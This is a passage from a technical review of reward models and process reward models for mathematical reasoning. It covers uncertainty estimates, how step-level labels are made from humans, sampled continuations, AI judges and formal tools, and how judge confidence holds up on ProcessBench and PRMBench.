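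Offsets can't explain failures on RewardMATH, a benchmark built on MATH500, because the reward model has to pick the one right solution from ten solutions to the same problem. *Confidence as a Reward* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists results for ten reward models that score whole solutions. Their accuracy ranges from 5% to 37%, and four of the ten did worse than the 10% expected by chance. Most of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better, but at least some popular reward models had learned preferences that were of little use for spotting a correct solution.

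Du and colleagues got better results from plain language models with no reward training. They used the probability that a model assigns to the final answer, given the reasoning. This picked the right solution 27% of the time with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 40% with a 32-billion-parameter one. Across eight models, those that were better at solving the problems were also better at picking the right solution (a correlation of 0.83). The signal may therefore depend heavily on the model's own ability to reach the answer. If so, it would be weakest on problems that the model can't solve, where a warning is most needed. This fits with what happened to the FuturixAI judge on hard problems.

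### Ensembles and Bayesian heads

The raw score of a preference-trained model is a poor guide to its own reliability, so developers usually add a separate uncertainty estimate. *RewardUQ* compares four ways to produce this estimate, using three sets of training comparisons and models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The two methods that need the most compute were tested only on models of up to 4 billion. Two of the four methods are ensembles, one with 20 small scoring heads on a shared language model and the other with 8 sets of light adjustments to the language model itself. Another method, dropout, computes the score 20 times with random parts of the network switched off and measures how much it varies.

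The fourth is a Bayesian linear head, and it works differently from the rest. It has one scoring head, and it estimates how well the training data pin that head down. If $z$ is the language model's internal summary of a response, the uncertainty is

$$u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = \sum_i (z_i^+ - z_i^-)(z_i^+ - z_i^-)^\top + \lambda I$$

where $z_i^+$ and $z_i^-$ are the summaries of the preferred and rejected responses in training comparison $i$, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the matrix invertible. The uncertainty is large when $z$ points in a direction in which the training responses rarely differed. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the score is correct. It measures how unfamiliar a response is, which statisticians call *epistemic* uncertainty, the kind that more data would reduce. (*Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from noise in the labels themselves, as when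 two raters disagree.) A fluent wrong proof that resembles thousands of training responses would get a low $u$.

Constant offsets in the scores cause trouble here too. The members of an ensemble can agree perfectly about which response is better and still have different offsets, which spread their scores apart in a way that looks like uncertainty. To prevent this, *RewardUQ* adds a training penalty that pulls each member's scores towards zero, and notes that people often overlook this step.

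The Bayesian head performed best in most settings, but the ensemble of scoring heads beat it on one of the three training sets. The starting model mattered more than the method. The methods that leave the language model frozen did much better when it had already been through reward training.

*RewardUQ* also found diminishing returns from size, and puts this down to larger models being more overconfident. Its ranking score gives credit for confident verdicts that match the preference label and takes it away for confident verdicts that don't:

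$$\text{RS}_{0.2} = \frac{\text{CT}}{w + 0.2(1-w)} - \frac{\text{CF}}{(1-w) + 0.2w}$$

Here $w$ is the share of comparisons that the model gets right, CT is the share that it gets right with confidence, and CF is the share that it gets wrong with confidence. In an invented example, a small model with $w = 0.80$, CT = 0.60 and CF = 0.05 scores 0.58, while a larger one with $w = 0.85$, CT = 0.75 and CF = 0.10 scores 0.54. The larger model is more accurate and more often confident when it is right, but it makes two thirds of its mistakes confidently, compared with a quarter for the small model. The measured pattern was similar but milder. As models grew, confident errors fell, but more slowly than confident correct verdicts rose. Small models had problems too. Most of their predictions were near 50%, and they were slightly overconfident in the few that they were sure of.

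All of these figures measure agreement with a preference label, averaged over very different kinds of item, which is a problem for judging mathematics. The test set, RewardBench, has four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. *RewardUQ* computes its measures within each category and then averages the four. Its appendix breaks the results down by method, training set and model size, but gives no separate figures for reasoning, mathematics or code. A method could do very well on chat and safety and badly on mathematics, and the published average might not show it.

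Few studies test ensemble or variance signals against an answer key. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares more than a dozen methods, including ensembles and dropout, by measuring how well the reward model predicts ratings for the half of the responses with the lowest uncertainty. On one dataset, the mean squared error was 0.43 for an ensemble's most certain half and 0.61 for a random half, so an ensemble's spread does carry information about error. But the ratings were human or AI judgments of helpfulness, overall quality or harm. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trains ten reward models and uses pairwise preference labels as its ground truth.

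Results like these don't show whether an ensemble's spread is wider on solutions that an answer key marks wrong. Testing this would require little new material, since *RewardUQ*'s code and many problems with answer keys are public. The test would have to compare solutions to the same problem, because differences in offset between problems would distort the scores. It would also need response length as a baseline, because the ensemble's spread might otherwise seem to identify wrong answers when it only reflects a problem's difficulty.

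## Where labels for single reasoning steps come from

Labels on single steps can show whether a right answer came from sound reasoning and where a wrong solution went wrong, which an answer checker can't do. But steps can't be checked against an answer key, because a problem may have dozens of valid solutions and a step like "let x be the smaller number" has no correct answer to compare it with. Researchers therefore get step labels from people, sampled continuations, AI judges or formal verification tools.

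### Human labels

PRM800K, the best-known set of human step labels, comes from OpenAI. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had a generator built on GPT-4 write solutions to MATH problems with one step per line. Labellers then gave every step one of three labels. A *neutral* step is correct, reasonable in context, and contains only calculations that are easy to verify. A *positive* step meets the same conditions and also makes progress. Everything else is *negative*. Taken literally, these rules make a correct step negative if it contains too much algebra to verify easily, so a negative label doesn't necessarily mean the mathematics is wrong.

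The labellers saw the final answer, which could help them clear up their own misunderstandings, but no worked solution, which might have biased them toward one path. In the main phase they stopped at the first step they labelled negative. Most later work does the same, because it's hard to say whether a step is correct when it builds on an error.

Labellers produced nearly 1.1 million labels. After discarding quality-control items and steps that a labeller couldn't complete, Lightman and colleagues had about 800,000 labels, on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, which make up PRM800K. In each of ten rounds, they retrained their reward model and sent labellers the wrong-answer solutions that it scored highest. As a result, only 14% of the labelled solutions end in the right answer, although 73% of the steps are correct. In a smaller simulation, random selection needed about 2.6 times as much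 data as this method. But PRM800K is an odd dataset for testing confidence, because it contains so many solutions that a reward model had confidently misjudged.

People also make mistakes on this task. To join the main phase, a labeller had to agree with the researchers' own labels on at least 75% of 30 screening questions. The researchers kept mixing in more such questions and removed labellers whose work became too poor. The 75% threshold shows how much disagreement the researchers would accept, but it doesn't measure how often two admitted labellers would agree.

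Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBench*, give a more direct measure. They had GPT-4o plant errors in correct solutions from PRM800K, so they knew in advance which steps were supposed to be wrong. People scored 83.8 out of 100 on the benchmark's combined measure, and the best model tested scored 68.8. People scored 96.2 on a subset of entirely correct solutions and did worst on spotting redundant steps (80.2), though it is debatable whether redundancy is an error. Five volunteers who checked a tenth of the benchmark judged a little over 92% of the planted changes to be correct and reasonable. Some of the rest may not be real errors, so some of the labellers' apparent misses may not be mistakes.

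### Labels from sampled continuations

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, found a way to do without labellers. They define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer, and they measure it by letting a model, the completer, try to finish the solution:

1. Cut the solution off just after the step.
2. Have the completer write several continuations, each ending in a final answer. Wang and colleagues used eight.
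3. Run an answer checker on each one.
4. Turn the number of successes into a label.

If $K$ of $N$ continuations reach the right answer, the two usual labels are

$$y_{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } K \ge 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } K = 0 \end{cases} \qquad\qquad y_{\text{soft}} = \frac{K}{N}$$

Wang and colleagues trained on hard labels largely because a yes-or-no label fits the standard way of training a language model. Their set covers about 440,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems, several times as many as PRM800K, and needed no human judgments beyond the answer keys. When a 67-billion-parameter generator wrote 256 solutions per MATH problem, the one their reward model chose was right 47.0% of the time, compared with 45.4% for majority voting and 45.3% for an outcome reward model.

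This method takes a lot of computing, since a ten-step solution needs 80 continuations, and much of the later work tries to use fewer. A binary search for the error tests far fewer steps than checking every one, because if the completer can still reach the right answer from step 5, the search can skip to the later steps. Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2025), in *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation*, reduce the number further by testing the steps where the generator's uncertainty about its next words jumps the most. On 1,500 solutions, this took 69,000 continuations, compared with 105,000 for the binary search.

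These labels would be a poor choice for testing whether uncertainty can be used to find errors, because the labels are themselves partly based on uncertainty. Han and colleagues also mark every step as correct in any solution that reaches the correct answer. This shortcut is reasonable for grade-school problems but bad for competition problems, where Guo and colleagues found sound reasoning in only half of the solutions with correct answers.

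Lee, Hong and Lee (2026) use almost no continuations in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*. They label each step by measuring how much it raises a model's log-probability for the right answer, then subtracting the average rise for a few wrong answers. This cut labelling time by 84% and generated text by 98% compared with eight continuations. Reward models trained on these labels scored 58.8 on PRMBench, against 38.8 for continuation labels on the same solutions. However, the labels depend on the probability the labelling model gives the answer. If the model has memorised the answer, that probability is already high before the first step, so good steps may seem to add little.

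### A valid step and a promising step

A human label records whether a step is valid given the steps before it. Continuations estimate something else, the chance that a particular completer $\pi$ gets to the right answer from this point:

$$q_\pi = P(\text{final answer is right} \mid \text{problem, steps so far, completer } \pi)$$

The two often agree, since it is harder to reach the right answer from a false statement. They can come apart in either direction.

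For example, a problem might ask how many pencils are left when someone removes 8 from 3 boxes of 12, and one step of the solution might read "3 × 12 = 38". The completer might then correct the error by continuing with "checking that, 3 × 12 is 36, so 28 are left". If seven of the eight continuations do this, the soft label is 0.875 and the hard label is "right", but a human labeller would mark the step wrong.

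The solution to an olympiad problem might open with a valid but unusual substitution, followed by long algebra. If a small completer makes a sign error in all eight attempts, both labels for the substitution are zero even though the step is correct.

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared hard labels from seven completers with human labels from PRM800K. The two matched on only 61% to 67% of steps. Across PRM800K, 73% of steps are correct, so if the tested steps have a similar mix, marking every step correct would have matched the human labels more often.

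A bigger completer didn't improve agreement with the human labels. General-purpose Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters matched them 61% and 63% of the time, while a mathematics model with 1.5 billion matched them 66% of the time. This is probably because a stronger completer gets stuck less often after a valid step but also repairs more wrong steps.

Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *SCAN* by comparing the first wrong step that people had marked in each of 3,400 solutions with the first step from which all eight of the completer's continuations failed. The completer's mark usually came too early on problems it rarely solved. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model, marks that came too late fell mostly on problems it usually solved, because it could repair the first error, and sometimes the next, before there were too many to recover from. For a Llama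 model of similar size, the late marks were spread more evenly across problems.

Both papers offer partial remedies. Xie and colleagues have an AI judge read each successful continuation and count it as a failure if a later step corrects the step under test. Agreement with the human labels rose to between 67% and 71%. This only helps with errors that a later step corrects. If every continuation from a valid step fails, nothing in them shows that the step was valid.

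Ding and colleagues instead divide a step's success rate by the completer's success rate on the whole problem, capping the result at 1. If a completer solves the problem 40% of the time from scratch and 30% of the time when continuing from the step, the step gets 0.75. They also leave out wrong solutions to problems that the completer rarely solves, because those labels are the least reliable. This makes the training data cleaner, but it removes the hard problems, where a reward model's warnings would be most useful.

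$q_\pi$ is useful for choosing which of several half-finished solutions to continue, because that choice depends on whether this generator will finish, and a valid step that leads to a dead end doesn't help. But $q_\pi$ doesn't measure whether a step is valid. A reward model trained on continuations might score "3 × 12 = 38" at 0.9, which would be an accurate forecast of further continuations but a confident error when compared with a human label. A test of the model's confidence can therefore give opposite results on the same step, depending on where the labels came from.

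Continuation labels and human or AI-judge labels also combine differently across steps. Suppose a completer has a 50% chance of success from each of three successive steps. The chance of a right answer is 0.5, which is already the last step's score, but multiplying the three scores gives 0.125. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) confirmed this in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. Reward models trained on continuation labels picked better solutions when only the last step's score counted, while those trained on human or AI-judge labels did better with the product or the minimum of all the step scores.

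### How noisy eight continuations are

Suppose the completer really does have a 50% chance of success from some step. The fraction of successes in $N$ continuations has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{N}}$$

which is 0.18 for 8 continuations and 0.125 for 16. With 8, about one such step in 14 will show at most one success or at least seven. Halving the error takes four times as many continuations.

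For hard labels the noise works differently, because one success is enough:

| True success rate | Chance of the label "right", 8 continuations | 16 continuations |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 15% |
| 5% | 34% | 56% |
| 20% | 83% | 97% |
| 50% | 99.6% | almost 100% |

Even if the completer almost never recovers from a step, the hard label still has a one-in-three chance of marking that step right with 8 continuations, and a better than even chance with 16. With enough continuations, it marks any step right if success from there is possible at all.

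Too few continuations cause the opposite problem, in which valid steps are labeled "wrong". Suppose a sound solution has five steps, each with a 20% success rate. With 8 continuations, there is a 60% chance that at least one of the five gets no successes and is labeled "wrong". With 16, the chance falls to 13%. Going from 8 to 16 therefore keeps many valid steps on hard problems from being mislabeled, but it also labels many more bad steps as correct. Each valid step labeled "wrong" also affects the rest of its solution, because the usual practice is to drop everything after the first wrong step. If the second step gets no successes by chance, a sound five-step solution becomes a training example of a solution that fails at the second step.

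The hard label omits the number of successes, which helps show how reliable the label is. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) proves that positive labels based on few successes are the least reliable. For example, if a data set has equally many steps with 5% and 50% success rates, a step with one success in eight attempts has a 90% chance of being one of the 5% steps. A step with four successes is almost certainly one of the 50% steps.

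Zhang and colleagues tried every cutoff from one success in eight to seven in eight, and their reward models got worse as the cutoff rose. This is probably because valid steps on hard problems often have low success rates too, so a stricter cutoff mislabels more valid steps than it catches bad ones. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026) instead compares a step's success rate with the rate before that step. People who checked 450 of the resulting labels corrected 46, or 10%. That is much lower than the 33% to 39% disagreement that Xie and colleagues found, but the tasks differ, and people probably disagree with a label less often when they see it before judging the step.

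Soft labels avoid the cutoff, but a soft label of 0.5 is ambiguous because it doesn't show how many continuations it is based on. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) trains on about 200,000 solutions with soft labels and describes values near 0.5 as uncertain estimates. But a step that succeeds in 50 of 100 continuations has a well-measured success rate of 0.5, while a step that succeeds in 2 of 4 could easily have a true rate of 0.2. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, note that rerunning 16 continuations from the same point can give a different count, so they train on the counts and have the reward model predict the reliability of its own score.

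### AI judges and consensus filtering

An AI judge can label steps as a human labeller would, by reading the solution and deciding whether each step is valid. These labels don't depend on whether a completer can finish the solution, but they do depend on the judge's accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which Zhang and colleagues used as their labeller, tends to miss errors. On very hard competition problems, it accepted 91% of the sound solutions but found the first wrong step in only 37% of the faulty ones.

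Running the judge many times can make its labels more accurate. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model check each solution 16 times and took a majority vote on every step. They also labelled 788 steps themselves without looking at the judge's labels. The vote agreed with their labels on 89% of the steps, and a single check on 76%. Labelling 64,000 solutions this way takes about a million checks. Voting can't remove an error that the judge makes every time.

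Giving the judge the answer key also helped, but slightly less than voting did. On a test of error detection, a reward model trained on labels made with the key scored 66.4, while one trained on single checks without it scored 63.9. Rahman and colleagues attribute the shortfall to anchoring, because the judge passed flawed steps when the final answer was right and failed sound steps when it was wrong. Yeadon and colleagues similarly found that a reference answer didn't help judges catch faulty reasoning behind a right answer.

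How well a judge labels a step also depends on what "right" means for that step. *PRO-Step* (2026) labels steps in tasks where a generator searches for documents, reasons about them and answers. The researchers checked 50 attempts by hand and agreed with the AI labeller on 84% of the steps. A stronger model also audited the labels, and its agreement with the labeller varied by type of step. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for reasoning steps, where the labeller had to decide whether a passage of reasoning added useful information. The criteria for mathematical steps are usually less vague, but deciding whether a step "makes progress" under the PRM800K rules takes a similar kind of judgment.

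Zhang and colleagues combine the judge with continuations, keeping a solution only if both methods put the first error at the same step or both find no error. This *consensus filtering* works because the two methods tend to fail for different reasons. If a completer repairs an error, that is weak evidence of whether a reader would notice it. Filtering kept about 40% of 860,000 solutions, and a reward model trained on those did about as well as one trained on the judge's labels for all of them.

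Filtered labels are less suitable for testing confidence. The discarded 60% are the solutions on which two methods disagreed, and these are probably harder to judge than the rest. A reward model would make fewer mistakes on the remaining solutions than on an unfiltered set, and they would be an easier test of its confidence.

### Formal verification tools

A formal tool can determine conclusively whether a step is valid if the step is written in a language the tool can process. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) introduced FoVer, a method that gets its labels from two such tools. For logic puzzles, a program turns each step into an inference with its own premises and conclusion, and Z3, an automatic logic solver, checks whether the conclusion follows. For mathematics, a small Qwen model translates word problems at the level of GSM8K into formal statements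 for Isabelle, a proof assistant.

Labels from formal tools take little effort to produce, don't depend on whether a completer happens to reach the right answer, and are the same every time for the same step. But the problem has to be translated into a formal statement, and if the translation doesn't match the original, the tool's verdict is correct only for the translated version. A failed check in a proof assistant is also ambiguous, because the step may be false or the tool may not have found the proof. And most of what generators write, even in mathematics, is ordinary prose that nobody has formalised.

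FoVer assumes that a reward model trained to spot errors in material the tools can check will also spot them in material they can't. Rahman and Alsharari (2026), in *VeriBound*, summarise its results as improvements on competition mathematics and general reasoning questions as well as on logic and proofs. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues for keeping the formal check and dropping the reward model, because a programmatic check is much harder to game than a learned model. Its checks compare each step of a program with the declared types of that step's inputs and outputs. They catch every violation of the declared structure, but they can't detect wrong content in a step that has the right form.

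### Reward models trained on each kind of label

The most useful comparison is again from Zhang and colleagues, who trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on labels from different sources. They tested each version on ProcessBench, a set of solutions in which human experts marked the first wrong step. The ProcessBench F1 score is the harmonic mean of how often the model finds the first wrong step in a faulty solution and how often it accepts one with no errors, so it is low if either rate is low.

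| Source of labels | Training samples | F1, grade-school problems | F1, hardest competition problems | F1, average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Continuations (newer data) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| AI judge, same solutions as the row above | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

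Human labels gave the best average with the smallest dataset. The sample counts are only roughly comparable, because a sample is a whole solution in Math-Shepherd but can't be one in PRM800K, which has only 75,000 solutions. The newer continuation labels did best on easy problems, which makes sense because a completer that can solve nearly every grade-school problem rarely fails from a valid step. On the hardest problems, the reward model trained on these labels rejected many sound solutions, as the noise calculation predicts, and accepted only 54% of them. The model trained on Math-Shepherd data had the opposite fault, accepting 95% of the sound solutions but finding the first wrong step in only 4% of the faulty ones.

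The two middle rows differ only in their labels, so they can be compared directly. The bottom row is harder to interpret. People wrote the PRM800K labels for solutions by a different generator, and people also wrote the ProcessBench labels, with the same convention of marking the first wrong step. Some of the advantage of human labels probably comes from this match between the training and test labels. A reward model could predict its completer's success very well and still score poorly on ProcessBench.

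The order changed when the task was to pick the best of eight solutions. The newer continuation labels came first with an average of 65.9% correct answers, followed by the AI judge at 65.3%, human labels at 64.9% and Math-Shepherd at 64.3%. Majority voting, which uses no reward model, beat all four at 66.2%. The four kinds of label differ by only 1.6 percentage points on this task, and the choice between them matters far more for finding errors than for picking answers.

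The label sources differ most on solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Among the 259 such solutions in ProcessBench's hardest problems, the model trained on Math-Shepherd data caught the error in 1%, and the model trained on PRM800K caught it in 28%. Labels based on continuations are likely to miss these errors. A generator already got from the flawed step to the right answer once, so there's a fair chance that one of eight more attempts will too.

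PRM800K no longer gives the best results. With consensus filtering and 1.5 million samples, Zhang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model reached an average F1 of 73.5 and caught 56% of those 259 errors. The 72-billion-parameter judge that did the filtering scored 61.2. Rahman and colleagues got 67.5 with voted labels and no answer key, though with a base model twice the size. Xie and colleagues used the same 128,000 solutions throughout and varied only how they treated the labels. Plain continuation labels gave 30.4, removing repaired errors gave 44.3, and letting the reward model soften labels that strongly conflicted with its predictions gave 57.4. Labels adjusted by the reward model evidently make better training data, but they can't serve as an independent check on its confidence.

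General models have been ahead of all of these for some time. Zhang and colleagues' comparison includes o1-mini, a 2024 OpenAI reasoning model, which scored 87.9 with no training on step labels. Labels from a judge that good would presumably be much better than those in the table, but it is hard to measure how much better, because errors in the human labels would account for more of the disagreement between the judge and the human labels.

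The case for training on automatic labels is now strong. Developers can make many of them, including for new problems and new generators, whereas PRM800K covers 12,000 competition problems and one family of generators. Human labels are scarce, and fewer people can write them as the mathematics gets harder. But they don't inherit the blind spots of a completer or a judge, which matters most in testing, where a small set can be enough. Rahman and colleagues' 788 steps, for example, give an agreement rate of 89% with a margin of error of about two percentage points, or somewhat more because results for steps from the same solution tend to be correlated.

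## Confidence checked against human step labels

Human step labels allow a direct test of whether a reward model is less sure when it is wrong. In February 2025, Ye and colleagues ran this test on 150 of the 500 questions in PRM800K's test split. The solutions to those 150 questions contain 1,152 steps, of which labellers had marked 129 (11.2%) as wrong. Ye and colleagues counted "neutral" steps as correct.

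Their judge was Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct, a 72-billion-parameter mathematics model that they prompted but did not train for the task. For each step, its input was the problem and the solution up to that point.

### How CoT Entropy works

The judge writes the ten critiques with a lot of randomness (a temperature of 1.0). A program adds up the probabilities for each verdict, rescales the two totals to sum to one and computes their entropy. Ye and colleagues call this CoT Entropy, after "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The final verdict comes from a separate critique, written with almost no randomness (a temperature of 0.1).

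Suppose seven critiques end in "no error", each with a probability of 0.9, and three end in "error", each with 0.8. The totals are 6.3 and 2.4, which rescale to 0.72 and 0.28. The entropy is 0.59, close to the 0.69 of an even split. If the three "error" verdicts had probabilities of only 0.55, the entropy would drop to 0.51, because less confident verdicts count for less. A version that counted verdicts and ignored their probabilities did worse than the full method, so the probabilities carry some information.

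Entropy measures whether the ten critiques agree with each other, not whether they agree with the verdict, which comes from a separate critique. If the verdict is "error" and all ten critiques end in "no error", the entropy is close to zero and the verdict counts as very certain. This is probably rare, but using the share of the ten critiques that support the verdict as the confidence score would avoid it.

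### What an AUROC of 0.680 is worth

| Signal | What it measures | AUROC for a correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| CoT Entropy | Disagreement among the ten verdicts | 0.680 |
| Critique similarity, small text-comparison model | How alike the ten critiques are in meaning | 0.661 |
| Critique similarity, larger model | The same | 0.616 |
| Random scores | Nothing | 0.521 |
| Naive entropy | How predictable the critiques' wording is | 0.408 |
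| P(True) | The judge's probability that its verdict is right, given ten alternatives | 0.329 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means that mistaken verdicts tend to have higher confidence than correct ones. At 0.329, a randomly chosen mistaken verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen correct one about two times in three. Reversing the ranking would give 0.671, about as good as CoT Entropy. But a developer would need labelled steps to find out that the ranking was reversed, and the next judge might not have the same fault.

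CoT Entropy ranked first, but its lead over the best similarity measure is small. With about 260 mistaken verdicts, the AUROC would have a standard error of around 0.02 even if all the steps were independent, and steps from the same solution are not.

The judge was also not very good at the task. Its accuracy was 77.4%, while calling every step right would have scored 88.9%. Its F1 was 0.400. F1 here is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged steps that are wrong) and recall (the share of wrong steps that the judge flags), which differs from the ProcessBench F1. Without a written critique, accuracy rose to 83.8% but F1 fell to 0.352, because the judge then accepted nearly every step.

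Accuracy and F1 together are enough to reconstruct roughly what the judge did:

| | Verdict "error" | Verdict "no error" |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller marked the step wrong | 87 | 42 |
| Labeller accepted the step | 218 | 805 |

The judge's "no error" verdicts were right 95% of the time and its "error" verdicts only 29% of the time. On these counts, a crude rule that ignores the critiques and treats every "no error" verdict as certain and every "error" verdict as doubtful would have an AUROC of about 0.87. That is far above the 0.680 of CoT Entropy, the best signal in the table, yet the rule is useless for finding wrong steps because it rejects every verdict that found one. An AUROC over all verdicts pooled together is therefore a poor guide here. It would be more useful to compute the AUROC separately for the "error" verdicts, where a developer most needs to know which flags to believe.

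The counts may also explain why higher P(True) scores went with lower accuracy. If the judge gave its highest scores when it flagged an error, its most confident verdicts were mostly false alarms.

Ye and colleagues partly addressed this by also measuring F1 on the verdicts that remain after discarding the least certain ones. Averaged over every cutoff that keeps at least 30% of the verdicts, F1 was about 0.50 with CoT Entropy and 0.40 with random scores. This is a real improvement, but a developer who discards the doubtful verdicts still has a judge that either misses many wrong steps or flags many good ones.

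### Lack of knowledge or noise in the labels

Ye and colleagues also split the uncertainty into two parts. Write $p_i$ for the judge's probabilities of "error" and "no error" after critique $i$, and $H$ for entropy. Then

$$\underbrace{H\Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i\Big]}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i H[p_i]}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \text{epistemic}$$

If the judge puts the probability of an error at 100% after five critiques and at 0% after the other five, the average entropy is zero, so all the uncertainty is epistemic. If it puts the probability at 50% after every critique, all the uncertainty is aleatoric.

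All three quantities detected mistakes better than random scores did. The total did best, the epistemic part did almost as well, and the aleatoric part did worst. Ye and colleagues conclude that most of the mistakes they could identify come from the judge's lack of knowledge, not from noise in the labels.

The experiment doesn't support that conclusion very well. In the usual form of this calculation, each $p_i$ comes from a different model that fits the training data, so disagreement among the models shows what the data leaves open. Here every $p_i$ comes from the same weights, and the spread comes from random sampling. Lowering the temperature to zero would make all ten critiques identical and the "epistemic" part zero, without reducing the uncertainty it is meant to measure. The epistemic part is also close to zero when all ten critiques repeat the same false claim, which is where it should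 be largest.

The result could also be nearly automatic, because a judge that has just written a paragraph on why a step is wrong will usually put nearly all its probability on "error". The average entropy is then tiny, so the epistemic part nearly equals the total, whatever caused the mistake.

Some evidence also suggests that critiques aren't independent examinations of a step. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, looked at cases where Qwen3-8B misjudged solutions. When it missed an error, its critique tended to copy the faulty calculation instead of redoing it. When it rejected a good step, it tended to treat a matter of style as a mistake. The researchers suspected that the model leans towards a verdict before it writes the critique, so they adjusted its internal state at the paragraph break just before the critique. This made the model stricter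 or more lenient, depending on the direction of the change. If the model does lean towards a verdict first, ten critiques of the same step would partly be justifications of that verdict.

Sampling still helps because the judge's bias varies from one attempt to the next. Zhou and colleagues built their adjustment from faulty solutions in which the same model missed the error in some of 16 attempts and found it in others. Rahman and colleagues likewise got much better step labels from a vote over 16 checks than from a single check. Disagreement among critiques is therefore a reasonable warning sign, but it shouldn't be treated as a measure of the gaps in the judge's knowledge.

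The aleatoric part comes entirely from the judge's own probabilities, with no information about how much labellers disagree. Properly testing whether it reflects label noise would need several labels for each step, to see whether it is larger where labellers disagree.

### ProcessBench and PRMBench

Newer tests mostly use ProcessBench, which Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built from 3,400 solutions by twelve open models. The problems come from GSM8K, MATH and two harder sets of competition problems, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. A language model divided the solutions into steps of similar size, because some models start a new paragraph for each idea and others for each line. Experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics then marked the first wrong step in each solution, or recorded that there was none.

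Three experts labelled each solution. If they disagreed, Zheng and colleagues brought in up to two more until three gave the same answer. They dropped the roughly 30% of solutions where that never happened. Among the solutions they kept, the first three experts agreed on 95.9% of the error-free grade-school solutions and 47.8% of the faulty Omni-MATH solutions. The experts could consult reference solutions, because without them they hesitated on problems they weren't sure how to solve.

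As with consensus filtering, dropping disputed solutions from ProcessBench makes its labels more reliable but removes the cases where a sensible judge should be least certain. The benchmark therefore can't be used to test whether a judge is least certain there.

ProcessBench scores only verdicts, but it shows the problem with applying a cutoff chosen on easy problems to hard ones. One family of process reward models gives numerical scores, and Zheng and colleagues chose the cutoff that worked best on grade-school problems. With that cutoff, the 7-billion-parameter model had an F1 of 70.8 on those problems and 21.0 on Omni-MATH. Harder mathematics probably accounts for most of the drop, though a badly placed cutoff would make it worse.

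Song and colleagues' PRMBench, which has 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels, breaks results down by type of error. They had GPT-4o insert the errors, which let them sort the errors into nine categories, including redundant steps, circular reasoning, contradictions between steps and missing conditions. Another category is false statements made with great confidence. The open process reward models did no worse on these than on ordinary false statements (64.2 against 61.5 on average), so a confident tone didn't seem to lower their scores much. They scored lowest on redundant steps (50.5) and only slightly higher on circular reasoning (52.9).

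PRMBench also shows that reward models err in different directions. ReasonEval-7B accepted 95.5% of the correct steps but caught only 21.2% of the wrong ones, while Skywork-7B accepted 30.1% of the correct steps and caught 79.7% of the wrong ones. Ye and colleagues' judge also raised too many false alarms. The doubtful verdicts are a lenient model's acceptances and a strict model's rejections. A confidence signal can therefore look good on one judge because it is higher for the type of verdict that judge more often gets right, and then fail on another.

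### Step probabilities from a calibrated judge

Agnihotri and Kapoor tested probabilities as well as verdicts on ProcessBench. For each of 16,548 labelled steps, they gave the judge from *Calibrated Decision Rewards* and the ordinary judge on the same backbone the solution up to that point and asked, "is this step correct?" They compared both judges with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model that Zhang and colleagues had trained for this task.

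| Step scores | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judge, uncorrected | 0.940 | 0.122 | 0.211 |
| Ordinary judge, 100 labels | 0.940 | 0.058 | 0.015 |
| Process reward model, 100 labels | 0.954 | 0.051 | 0.012 |
| FuturixAI judge, uncorrected | 0.972 | 0.051 | 0.073 |
| FuturixAI judge, 100 labels | 0.972 | 0.041 | 0.011 |

With 100 labels for the correction, the FuturixAI judge's ECE fell from 0.073 to 0.011, but the other two ended up almost as low, and so would a constant score equal to the base rate. The FuturixAI judge still had the better Brier score and AUROC. ProcessBench has 2,221 faulty solutions. If each contributes one wrong step, about 13% of the steps are wrong, and a constant score at that rate would have a Brier score of 0.116. The ordinary judge's uncorrected scores had a slightly worse Brier score than that, although they ranked the steps well.

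The AUROC of 0.972 is a type 1 figure, for ranking steps, so it can't be compared with Ye and colleagues' 0.680, a type 2 figure for ranking verdicts. Agnihotri and Kapoor don't publish a type 2 figure for steps. They do report a low Brier score, so the judge can't be making many mistakes with scores near 0 or 1. It is still unknown whether its mistakes are mostly ones it was uncertain about.

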